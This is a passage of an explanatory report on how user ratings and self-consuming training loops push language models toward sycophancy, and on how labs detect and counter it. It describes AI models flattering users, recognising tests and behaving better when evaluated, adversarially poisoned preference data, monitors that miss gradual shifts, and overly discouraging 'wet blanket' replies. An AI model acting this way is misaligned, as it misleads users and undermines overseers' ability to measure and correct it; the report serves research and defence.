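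Falahati and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 answers and then trained on a selection of them. The selection used two rewards, one from a model that scores helpfulness and one from a safety classifier. Selecting for only one of these qualities reduced the other. An even mixture kept both scores competitive and the writing more varied, with about 60% of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47% to 49% under a single reward. The averages do not distinguish between a model that kept some very helpful answers and some very safe ones, as the theory predicts, and one that learned to write answers that were fairly good on both counts.

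A test with images went worse for minorities. Two simulated curators each wanted a different class of picture, and the team retrained an image generator for 25 rounds. Entropy measures how evenly the pictures are spread over ten classes, from 0 for a single class to 2.3 for an even spread. The middle column below shows values calculated from the theory for tastes that differ sharply.

| Smaller curator's share of selections | Entropy if its class keeps that share | Measured entropy |
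|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.10 |

The preferences of a curator who made 30% or less of the selections almost disappeared from the results. The theory allows this when preferences are weak, and imperfect training could also have caused it. Either way, a group that makes a quarter of the selections may end up with less than a quarter of the output.

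### Curators who want the model to fail

A company could hire people to pose as a competitor's users and deliberately choose bad outputs. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study how much damage this would do. The averaging formula still applies, with genuine users in the Owner's place and hostile ones in the Public's. Let *r* be the genuine users' reward, *h* the hostile users' reward and *s* the hostile share of selections. With large pools, one round changes the average of exp(*r*) by

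(1 − *s*) × variance of exp(*r*) / average of exp(*r*) + *s* × covariance of exp(*r*) and exp(*h*) / average of exp(*h*).

The first term is never negative, but the second is negative if the hostile users tend to reward what genuine users dislike. Wei and Zhang prove that the model keeps improving for genuine users when the covariance is positive, and that this guarantee fails when the covariance is negative.

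The formula does not depend on motive. If *r* is the developer's reward and *h* is that of sincere users, it also describes a conflict over values. Users advance the developer's goal when they pick working code, but they may also pick flattery, which sets that goal back.

Wei and Zhang retrained an image generator for simulated users who liked aeroplanes most and trucks least. In each round, it produced 50,000 images, half of which went into the next round's training. When the recorded preferences were left unaltered, aeroplanes became more common. When the researchers reversed a random 20% of the preferences, the generator still made a reasonable number of images from the best-liked classes, although results varied from run to run. When they chose which 20% to reverse, it made mostly images from the least-liked classes. Image quality did not fall much, so a developer that checked only quality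 would have missed the attack.

This is more damage than one would expect from the 20% figure. In the two-answer example above, hostile users who made a fifth of the selections would keep the unwanted answer at about 11%. One likely reason is that a reward model was trained on the reversed preferences and could then misjudge images that no attacker had touched. A developer that trains a preference model on its users' ratings is vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

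Adding real data did not undo the effect of the attack. When Wei and Zhang mixed real images into the training set, the output moved towards the real mix of classes, not towards what users liked. Real data can dilute an attack, but they contain no information about the preferences that the attackers distorted. Developers could also discard unusual choices, but they might then lose the sincere choices of a minority.

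### Models that learn from each other

Users of one developer's model can influence a rival's model even if they have never used it. Their choices shape the first model, whose outputs can then enter the rival's training data. For example, Alpaca, a 2023 model, was fine-tuned on instructions and answers generated by another language model.

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that train on real data, their own outputs and each other's. Human curators select some of the outputs. The researchers prove that the pair settles into a single stable state if both models use enough real data, though the amount needed depends on the models.

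For a model that trains only on its own outputs, more human curation brings it closer to what its curators want. With two models, the effect of slightly raising one model's curated share *c* is

1/(1 − *c*) × ⟨*a*, *S* × *d*⟩.

Here *d* is the direction in which the curated examples push the model, and *a* is the direction that would most improve its alignment, which the researchers measure by its own users' average reward. The matrix *S* accounts for how both models keep affecting each other until they settle. The brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two directions are less than 90 degrees apart and negative when they are further apart. Even if *d* is close to *a*, *S* can turn it far enough to make the inner product negative.

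An invented example shows how. Suppose that curated examples raise a model's candour by 1 point but lower its level of detail by 1.5. A second model learns from the first and feeds back 0.8 of each change in the other trait, so that a loss of detail returns as a loss of candour. The first model settles where

candour = 1 + 0.8 × detail and detail = −1.5 + 0.8 × candour,

which puts candour at −0.56. The curators pushed for more candour and got less. Zhang and colleagues give an example of the same reversal, but with their numbers the pair would never settle, because one kind of disturbance grows by 64% each time it passes through both models.

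Their image experiment is better evidence, because the two generators did settle. One generator's simulated users liked warm colours and the other's liked cool ones. Each generator trained on 8,000 images per round, half real and half curated. The researchers then gave the warm generator 2,000 more curated images per round. This raised its reward when up to 30% of its synthetic images came from the cool generator, but lowered it when the share was higher. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to conflicting preferences in the curated data. When both generators depended heavily on each other, rewards stayed low and more curation made little difference.

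A developer at odds with its users might add more human-approved examples. This could backfire if many of them come from a rival's model and reflect the taste of the rival's users. Using less data from other models or more real data would reduce the risk. Once a model has enough real data to settle, its alignment can differ from that of a model trained only on real data by at most an amount proportional to the share of synthetic data.

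Testing a model only on its intended task can miss the influence. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B entirely on each other's data. One copy was meant to summarise long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts. Each copy's score on its own task hardly changed, but its score on the other copy's kind of text rose.

### Tastes that follow the model

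People may come to like what they see often. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect to the retraining loop. After each round, users' tastes move part of the way towards the new model's average output. If 55% of answers are flattering and users start out indifferent, exposure makes them slightly prefer flattery. They then pick flattering answers more often, and the next model flatters more.

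When a model trains only on outputs that users have selected, any single kind of output can become permanent, so that the model produces nothing else and users want nothing else. Wei and colleagues call this lock-in, and say that a kind of output with a large enough early lead will reach it. But their proof requires a very large lead. When the kinds of output have nothing in common, it covers only cases where one kind already makes up at least 87.5% of the total and users' tastes already lean strongly towards it.

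The experimental results go beyond what was proved. The team retrained an image generator for 20 rounds with simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes, and aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95%. When the users initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. In a similar test with GPT-2, sports stories grew to more than 90% of its news texts within ten rounds.

Users' tastes hardly moved in these runs because each round shifted them only 1% of the way towards the model's output. After 20 rounds, the original taste still had a weight of 82%. The experiments therefore mostly confirm Ferbach and colleagues' earlier finding that a fixed taste takes over. When Wei and colleagues made tastes change much faster, aeroplanes took over more slowly because users at first adapted to output that was still varied.

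If users come to prefer what they are used to, which model they get first matters more than the order of selection within a round. A developer that releases a candid model first may teach its users to like candour, and one that starts with a flattering model may find that model hard to withdraw. The protests over GPT-5 fit this account, since many of the protesters had talked to GPT-4o for months, but they may have liked its warmth from the start.

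### How much outside data a developer needs

The remedy that Wei and colleagues propose is reference data, a fixed collection from outside the loop that the developer adds in every round. If model outputs make up a share *m* of the training data, then

new model = (1 − *m*) × reference data + *m* × outputs that users selected.

With enough reference data, the loop has only one possible outcome, whatever the original model and tastes. Wei and colleagues prove a general condition for this, but it is much stricter than necessary. At the strength of preference in their experiments, the condition would limit model outputs to about one ten-billionth of the training data. In practice, the image generator stayed close to an even mix of classes when model outputs made up 10% of the data.

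A separate calculation for the simplest case gives a more useful figure. Take two unrelated kinds of answer, large pools and reference data split evenly between them. Let *g* be the reward gap between the two kinds once users have come to prefer one of them completely. The loop then has a single outcome if the reference share is greater than

*g* / (*g* + 2).

The developer needs more than half of its training data to come from outside when the gap is 2, as in the cover-letter example, and more than 71% when the gap is 5, as in the experiments. With a gap of 5 and only 50% outside data, whichever kind of answer took an early lead would settle at about 73%.

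A single long-run outcome may not be a good one, since reference data split evenly between candour and flattery lead to answers that are split the same way. A developer that wants candour should choose candid reference data. If the next model reproduces the mix it trains on, and candid reference data make up 60% of that mix, at least 60% of its answers will be candid, even if every user is hostile and selects flattery.

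The choice of reference data can matter more than the amount. Wei and colleagues tried to keep each of four image classes at 8% or more. When half of the training data was reference data spread evenly across all ten classes, the four classes ended at 5.9% to 7.7%. When only a third was reference data but almost all of it came from those four classes, they ended at 8.4% to 11.3%. By analogy, a developer worried about flattery would do better to add candid assessments of people's own work than more general text.

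### From small experiments to production training

The largest language model in these experiments had 1.5 billion weights, and the GPT-2 model had 124 million. Formulas, classifiers and reward models made the selections in place of human users, often with extreme preferences. Zhang and colleagues describe their experiments as stress tests and existence proofs, and some of their generators ended up producing images of almost a single colour. These results show that more curation can backfire, but they do not show how often it does in commercial training.

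Real models also learn less exactly than the theory assumes. GPT-2 wrote an uneven mix of news topics even when it trained only on evenly balanced reference data. It produced the topic that Wei and colleagues wanted to protect at about 37.5% of the predicted level. After they raised the target to compensate, the topic ended at 14%, just short of the intended 15%, even though 90% of the training data came from outside. A developer should therefore measure how much of a trait survives training rather than rely on its share of the data.

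The loops train each model to imitate the selected outputs. Reinforcement learning on a combined reward, which OpenAI also uses, favours answers that both the developer and the public like, as in the basic loop. The results for random curators would apply better if a developer trained on separate batches of examples, some chosen by its staff and some by users. A company may use both methods at different stages, so no single formula describes the whole process.

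Companies also intervene between rounds. The experiments ran for 10 to 54 rounds with fixed rules, whereas OpenAI withdrew its most flattering update within days. A gradual change in tone is harder to notice than a model that writes only about sport. Small corrections may work better than the formulas imply. Safety examples largely restored the values of Minder and colleagues' models while making up only about 5% of the later training, although no users were repeatedly selecting against those examples.

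## How labs detect a shift in character

A company can correct a model between rounds of training only if it notices that the model has changed. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o failed to stop the model's most flattering update. Goodfire, in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, argues that those tests gave the company little insight into what training had changed inside the model. Developers can look for signs of a change in the training data, in the finished version before release, and in users' conversations with it afterwards.

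### Scanning training data with persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to flag, before training, data that would change a model's character. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to one trait, such as sycophancy. It is more specific than the Assistant Axis, which measures only how closely a model matches its usual character.

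The method starts from the name of a trait and a short description:

1. A language model writes pairs of opposing instructions, such as one to agree with the user and one to put accuracy first, and questions that might bring out the trait.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Another language model scores each answer for the trait, and the researchers keep only the answers that followed their instruction.
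4. The researchers average the activations over each group of answers and subtract one average from the other.

The result is

*v* = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it).

To check a set of training examples, the researchers compare each answer with what the model would have written itself. Let *yᵢ* be the training answer to prompt *xᵢ* and *yᵢ*′ the model's own answer. The projection difference is

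Δ*P* = average of ⟨*a*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) − *a*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*′), *v*⟩,

where *a* is the mean activation over an answer and *v* is scaled to length 1. If Δ*P* is positive for sycophancy, the examples are more flattering than the model already is, and training on them will probably make it more so. Subtracting the model's own answers matters because some prompts draw warm replies from any model. If the training answers about condolence letters score 6 and the model's own also score 6, the difference is 0. If the training answers about cover letters score 4 and the model's own score 1, the difference is 3, although the raw score is lower.

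Chen and colleagues tested the method on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and mainly on three traits: sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make up facts. They fine-tuned the models on some datasets that showed a trait openly and on others that had different faults, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems. Some of these other datasets also changed the model's character. How far fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model then showed that trait.

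The method also worked on a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Fine-tuning on the examples with the highest projection difference strengthened the trait more than fine-tuning on random ones, even after a language model had filtered out examples that openly showed the trait. Requests for romantic or sexual role-play were among those that scored high for sycophancy, and a reviewer looking for excessive praise could easily have missed them.

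The same vector can prevent a shift. The team added a multiple of *v* to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning and stopped when training ended. The added vector pushes the model towards flattery, so the model can match the flattering examples with less change to its weights. Subtracting the vector from a finished model's activations also reduced the trait, but did more damage to general knowledge.

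A lab has to think of a trait before it can look for it, and the vector reflects the scoring model's idea of that trait. If that model scores only gushing praise as sycophantic, the vector may miss an answer that leaves out the letter's main fault. Reinforcement learning also leaves the lab with no fixed set of answers to scan, because the model being trained writes its own. The lab could instead scan the answers users have rated. If the ones users liked scored higher on the sycophancy vector than the ones they disliked, the lab would know before training that the reward favoured flattery.

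### Testing a version before release

The simplest sycophancy test asks a question twice, once neutrally and once after the user has stated a mistaken opinion, and counts how often the answer changes. Other tests use a judge model to grade replies to prompts that invite flattery. On the OpenAI test where GPT-4o scored 14.5%, the standard GPT-5 scored 5.2% and its reasoning version 4%, according to *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site Wizwand.

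OpenAI could check that result against real use. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in early A/B tests. The figures are close enough to suggest that the offline prompts were a reasonable guide to ordinary conversations at the time.

Automated audits test behaviour that develops over several turns. Anthropic reports that its open-source tool Petri has been part of the assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A researcher writes a short scenario description, called a seed. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model tries to use, and a judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy.

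For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers ran 181 seeds with each of two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per model. Judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored every transcript. Anthropic also runs a larger internal audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of third-party notes, reports that it covers roughly 30 traits and uses 2,300 sessions per model. The investigator model can rewind a conversation and try another approach, so it can follow up a weakness that a fixed list of prompts would miss.

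Using judge models from three companies reduces the risk that one judge favours its own developer's style, but all three may share a bias. If they were trained on human preferences, they could all score polite evasion as tact. Suppose one version of a model flatters users in 10% of its answers and the judges catch 80% of those cases, giving a measured rate of 8%. If the next version flatters in 12% of its answers, but more subtly, and the judges catch only half, the measured rate falls to 6% and the lab records an improvement. The lab could test for this by deleting the main criticism from some candid answers and checking whether the judges flag the edited versions.

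Slow change is hard to detect because the difference between one version and the next can be smaller than the random variation in the test. In a simple test with 362 conversations per version, where a tenth of the answers are flattering, chance alone can produce a gap of about four percentage points between two identical versions. If the true rate rose by one point with every update, it would double in ten updates, but a lab that compared each version only with the previous one would probably see nothing unusual. Rerunning the same test on a fixed older model and comparing new versions with it would reveal the rise.

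Even multi-turn audits are brief compared with months of use. Memory profiles and long personal histories can make a model agree with its user more, and an audit would have to include them to detect this effect.

### What the 2026 system cards report

Developers publish their test results in system cards, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The table shows 2026 results related to character. The Gemini result comes from Anthropic's Petri tests rather than from Google.

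| Model | Compared with | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Sycophancy markedly better, overly discouraging replies slightly more common | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 | Best results to date on the internal audit | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Similar on mental health, slightly more even-handed on politics | Anthropic |
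| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Safer replies to difficult requests drawn from real use | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | More often said that it was being tested | Anthropic |

Anthropic warns that Petri scores are meaningful mainly relative to each other, because the absolute values depend on how many of the seeds could bring out a trait. Two scores are comparable only if they were produced with the same seeds, auditors and judges. Petri 2.0 added 70 seeds and rewrote others, so its scores cannot be compared with those from the first version. Comparing scores within one publication is safer than comparing scores from different ones.

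Reductions in sycophancy reported for different companies' models are hard to compare. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a published check of vendors' claims, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. GPT-5's reduction was 64%, but the tests and starting points were different.

The result for Sonnet 5 shows why a lab should measure both sides of a trait. Sycophancy fell, but "wet blanket" responses, Anthropic's term for excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies, became slightly more common. These replies can fail users as badly as flattery does, for example by discouraging an applicant who has written a good cover letter. A test of sycophancy alone would have detected only the improvement.

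Overall scores can also hide changes in opposite directions. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour for Mythos 5.1, but that overall result does not show whether the model had become more flattering. Six days after publishing its own card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that GPT-6 Astra is reliable across settings.

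### Models that recognise a test

A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than with users. To reduce the clues that reveal a test in Petri, Anthropic's researchers rewrote seeds to include more realistic detail and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo an implausible message before the tested model sees it. Together, these changes cut by a median of 47.3% the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested.

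With the added realism, opportunities to misbehave came later and among more mundane material, and some models missed them. A model that misses an opportunity gets the same clean score as one that notices it and doesn't misbehave.

Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found such cases in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, using the method described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about what the model was processing.

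The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that these descriptions indicated Claude recognised an evaluation 26% of the time on a standard set of coding problems, compared with under 1% in real conversations. The descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer examined, so the commentary recommends confirming them by other means. It also raises the concern that rewarding a model for innocent-looking descriptions would teach it to satisfy the reader.

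Models seem to be recognising tests more often. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high for test-awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. A high score is supposed to mean that the awareness affected something the model did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic had found only modest effects for Sonnet 5.

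Without an estimate of how often a model recognises tests, comparisons between versions can mislead. Suppose a model flatters in 4% of the tests it recognises and in 10% of all other conversations. If it recognises 32% of tests, it flatters in 8.1% of tests overall. If a later version recognises 43%, that figure falls to 7.4%, even though the model flatters users as often as before.

Measures of test-awareness can conflict. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found the model more likely than its recent predecessors to say it was being tested, while Petri's results suggested the opposite. Anthropic trusted its own result, and also relied on pilot use by staff and on simulated settings that it believed the model could not tell from real ones.

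### Monitoring conversations after release

Studying real use avoids most of the problem of artificial tests but raises privacy concerns. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations without identifying details and group similar summaries. Clio discards groups small enough to expose an individual, and analysts see the rest. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team uses findings from large studies of usage to change Claude's behaviour and write new tests. The study of 1.5 million conversations shows how such work can find problems too rare for a pre-release test to catch.

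A change in the measured rate of a trait may come from a change in what users discuss instead of a change in the model. Suppose a model flatters in 2% of coding conversations and 20% of conversations about personal advice. If advice grows from 10% to 20% of use and coding makes up the rest, the overall rate rises from 3.8% to 5.6% with no change in the model. To separate the two causes, a lab can assign users to versions at random or compare rates within each subject.

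Some monitors examine conversations as they happen. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced self-assessment, in which Claude answers a short hidden question about the safety of a conversation after each of its replies. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The method takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation, and since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

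Self-assessment is designed to detect misuse and would be less suited to detecting slow changes in character. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion in 0.076% of Claude conversations. In a million conversations, a monitor for it with the same error rates would correctly flag about 590 and wrongly flag about 10,000. If the number of real cases doubled, total flags would rise by less than 6%. A slightly stricter new model, with a false-positive rate of 1.06% instead of 1%, would produce the same rise. Because each model assesses its own conversations, the assessor changes with every release, and a model that has become more flattering may also be less likely to flag flattery.

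Other monitors read a model's activations directly. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. The system starts with activation probes, which are small detectors trained on a model's internal activity. Later layers use a reviewing model and an investigating agent. Anthropic's interpretability team has also made this kind of monitoring a priority, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

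Lindsey thinks improving, evaluating and deploying such monitors is increasingly urgent, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models. The British government's AI Security Institute is cautious about monitoring in general, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many techniques as poorly understood.

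A monitor built to catch hacking or unauthorised actions could work perfectly and still miss a change in character. For example, an assistant that praises every cover letter breaks no usage policy, and none of its replies would look like an incident on its own.

### Isolating the effect of user ratings

Each of these instruments can show that a model has changed, but not that user ratings caused the change, because a developer usually changes several things in one update. To isolate the effect of the ratings, the developer would train matched versions from the same checkpoint, with the same data, settings and amount of training, and include user ratings in only some of them. It would also train each version several times, because results can differ by chance even when the setup is the same.

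Leaving out the thumbs ratings also gives the other rewards more influence. To control for this, a third version of the model could be trained on the same conversations with the ratings shuffled at random. Any difference between this version and the one trained on real ratings would come from what users approved of, while any difference between it and the one trained without ratings would come from adding a noisy reward.

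Interactions between changes require more versions. These invented sycophancy rates show why:

| | Without the update's other changes | With the other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Without user ratings | 10% | 12% |
| With user ratings | 13% | 22% |

Tested separately, the ratings add three percentage points and the other changes add two. A lab relying on those tests would expect a rate of 15% from the full update but get 22%. OpenAI blamed this kind of interaction for the flattery in its April 2025 update.

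Meta has published the closest thing to such a comparison. Han and colleagues' three versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The main results cover hearts, helpfulness and safety, so they show that the signal changed the model's answers but not how much it changed sycophancy. The study also had no shuffled version, which would have helped separate the effect of users' tastes from the effect of dividing a fixed training budget among more goals.

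Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published a matched comparison of this kind for sycophancy in their main assistants. Such a comparison need not be prohibitively expensive, because user ratings enter late in training and the versions can share all the training before that point. OpenAI built many candidates for the April update from slightly different recipes, so it may already have had some of the models needed for the comparison.

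## How labs counteract user pressure

A developer that finds that its users are pushing a model towards flattery can change the reward, wait longer before asking what users think, hold back a release, or let users choose a style. Each response has a drawback, usually that the developer learns less about what users need or that some users lose a product they prefer.

### Weakening the users' signal

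The simplest remedy is to give user ratings less weight. In the earlier cover-letter example, cutting the users' weight from 0.7 to 0.5 was enough to make candour win. But the model also learns less from complaints about broken code and from deserved approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human comparisons and found that people chose the more agreeable answer over the less agreeable one by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where the user was right.

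A cap leaves the weight on user scores unchanged but limits how much any answer can gain from being liked. In the same example, users scored the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. If the developer counts any user score above 0.6 as 0.6, the flattering answer's total falls from 0.68 to 0.54 and the candid answer wins with 0.62, even at the higher weight. However, once a good explanation and an outstanding one both reach the cap, training no longer rewards the outstanding one more.

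The penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived is more selective. It changes the reward *r* only when the user holds a false belief:

corrected reward = *r* − λ × *A*,

where *A* is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it does not. They set λ just high enough to stop training from making endorsement more common. Suppose the applicant wrongly believes that the letter is ready, and the flattering answer scores 0.68 against 0.62. Then λ is 0.06, which cancels the gap. A model that flattered 20% of the time before training would still do so 20% of the time afterwards, instead of 83%. The penalty prevents an increase but does not remove the flattery that was already there.

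The penalty also needs a reliable way to detect endorsement. Shapira and colleagues warn that people often imply their views, and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. For example, an answer that never mentions the letter's main fault might pass as neutral. They did not test the penalty in a full training run, but they cite earlier work that reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when choosing the best of several answers.

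Attempts to remove the bias toward agreeing with users from the reward model itself have had mixed results. In each of five reward models, *One Bias After Another* (2026) identified the direction in the activations that separates agreeing with a user's suggested answer from disagreeing, and removed it. It then measured how often a model switched from favouring the right answer to favouring a user's wrong one. For one model, the rate fell from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set of questions, but for another it rose from 75.6% to 88.7% on a set of mathematics questions.

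Splitting the reward into parts looks more promising. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes training with five reward terms: resisting pressure, using the evidence provided, staying consistent, avoiding mere agreement and being correct. Sycophancy fell on every measure in all five models tested. The method relies on questions that come with evidence, and many requests for personal advice don't include any.

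A developer could also change who does the rating. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, because that person shares the prompt's misconceptions. Nobody has yet confirmed this. Independent raters would avoid the problem, but they cost money and know less about the user's situation.

### Waiting for a later verdict

In April 2025, after withdrawing the version of GPT-4o that flattered users most, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This keeps users' influence but changes what they judge.

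Suppose the applicant rates the two answers again a month later, after hearing back from employers, and gives the candid one 0.8 and the flattering one 0.3. If a share *d* of the users' score comes from this later rating, the totals at a user weight of 0.7 are 0.62 + 0.21*d* for the candid answer and 0.68 − 0.35*d* for the flattering one. The candid answer scores higher once *d* exceeds about 0.11, so even a small amount of delayed feedback could reverse the result.

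Delayed feedback is harder to collect. Few people will answer a question about a month-old conversation, and those who do may not be typical. The developer also has to work out which of many conversations led to the outcome, and the model may have changed by the time the answers arrive. Waiting would not correct the ratings of people who never discover that the advice was bad, such as the Claude users who seemed to have adopted a false belief.

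Return visits are easier to measure than long-term usefulness but a poor substitute for it, since the flattering GPT-4o update did well on them. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It has not said what those measures are or how much they count. Users' immediate preferences still guide some decisions. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened its reasoning model's default thinking time because users preferred faster responses.

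### Letting behaviour block a release

A reward adds up several scores, so enough popularity can compensate for a loss of honesty, which a veto would prevent. In May 2025 OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, testers' doubts could have stopped the April update to GPT-4o.

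A veto based on judgement will also stop some good updates. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are too flattering, and testers object to eight of those and to 18 of the 90 acceptable ones. They would block 26 updates, more than two-thirds of them acceptable. Blocking an update also holds back everything else in it, including any gains in mathematics or coding.

The closest public example of such a rule being applied came after a release. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model, meant to improve the length of answers, within a week because automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. This shows that OpenAI will reverse a release because of a behavioural signal, but not that it will hold back a release that users like.

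OpenAI's notes on its models for January to August 2026 report no blocked launch. Its *ChatGPT release notes* for late September and October cover several GPT-6 launches and mention neither sycophancy nor a blocked release. Companies rarely announce products they decided not to ship, so these omissions are weak evidence either way.

### Rewarding fit with a specification

A developer can also reward answers that fit its written rules, but those rules can favour agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that might have this effect, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write scoring instructions for each without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is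 factually wrong".

The team then trained copies of a small Llama model for 1,000 steps. For each value, they trained one copy with a judge that emphasised the value and another with a judge that emphasised its opposite. The copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained to show the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the opposing copies was 0.3 points after ten steps and was still growing when training ended.

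A three-point gap is small, particularly since the team had searched for values likely to cause trouble. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. The experiment still gives developers a reason to check scoring instructions for phrases that equate kindness with agreement, but they also need to make sure the instructions don't reward needless discouragement. OpenAI's August 2026 update to its Model Spec clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

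OpenAI has documented some of its countermeasures better than others:

| Measure | When OpenAI announced or described it | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on long-term satisfaction | April 2025 | General statements only, with no published weight or measure |
| Choice of personalities | April 2025 | In use since August 2025 |
| Behaviour concerns can block a launch | May 2025 | No blocked launch announced |
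| Sycophancy tests before launch | May 2025 | Results published for GPT-5, further tests described in March 2026 |
| Known limitations listed with each update | May 2025 | Missing from the 2026 notes on changes in tone |
| Training towards the Model Spec | May 2025, as existing practice | In use, according to OpenAI's March 2026 account |

### Users choose the style, the developer fixes the values

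By January 2026, ChatGPT users could pick a base style and adjust traits such as warmth and emoji use. According to Simo, the model has the same capabilities in every preset. To explain why users' choices are limited, she wrote that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might consider making him always agree with her, which would clearly be a bad idea.

This compromise works only if a user can make a model warmer without also making it agree more. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether the two can be separated. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, making the tone warmer while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations and asked them questions with checkable answers.

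The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four tests. In the revised version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, error rates rose by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 8.6 on medical questions, and an average of 7.4 across the tests. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average on any single test. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. People who are upset and mistaken may be especially likely to choose a warm assistant, even though it would serve them worst.

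Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warmth was responsible by training three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models, with one exception, scored about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, so warmth did not simply make them less capable.

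Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) later disputed this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations, with the answers either left unchanged or rewritten to be warm. Average scores on the trivia, medical and common-misconception tests that both studies used fell by about 6 points, whichever version the models were trained on. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to training on conversations that differ from the tests, regardless of tone.

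The two results may be compatible. Shi and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion weights and about ten times as many conversations as the cold-style comparison, which used larger models. Small models might lose accuracy from any fine-tuning of this kind, while larger models might lose it mainly from fine-tuning for warmth. Nobody has run both comparisons on the same models.

Shi and colleagues also tried matching tone to the task. They trained models on 4,803 examples that were direct for mathematics, firm when a user pressed for agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The firm tone reduced sycophancy, and the Llama model resisted the user's views in 9.6% of answers, up from 3.7%. Uniformly warm training left the figure at 3.7%, so warmth did not add to sycophancy in this test. But the tone-matched model still sided with the user more than 90% of the time,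 so developers have to train against agreement directly.

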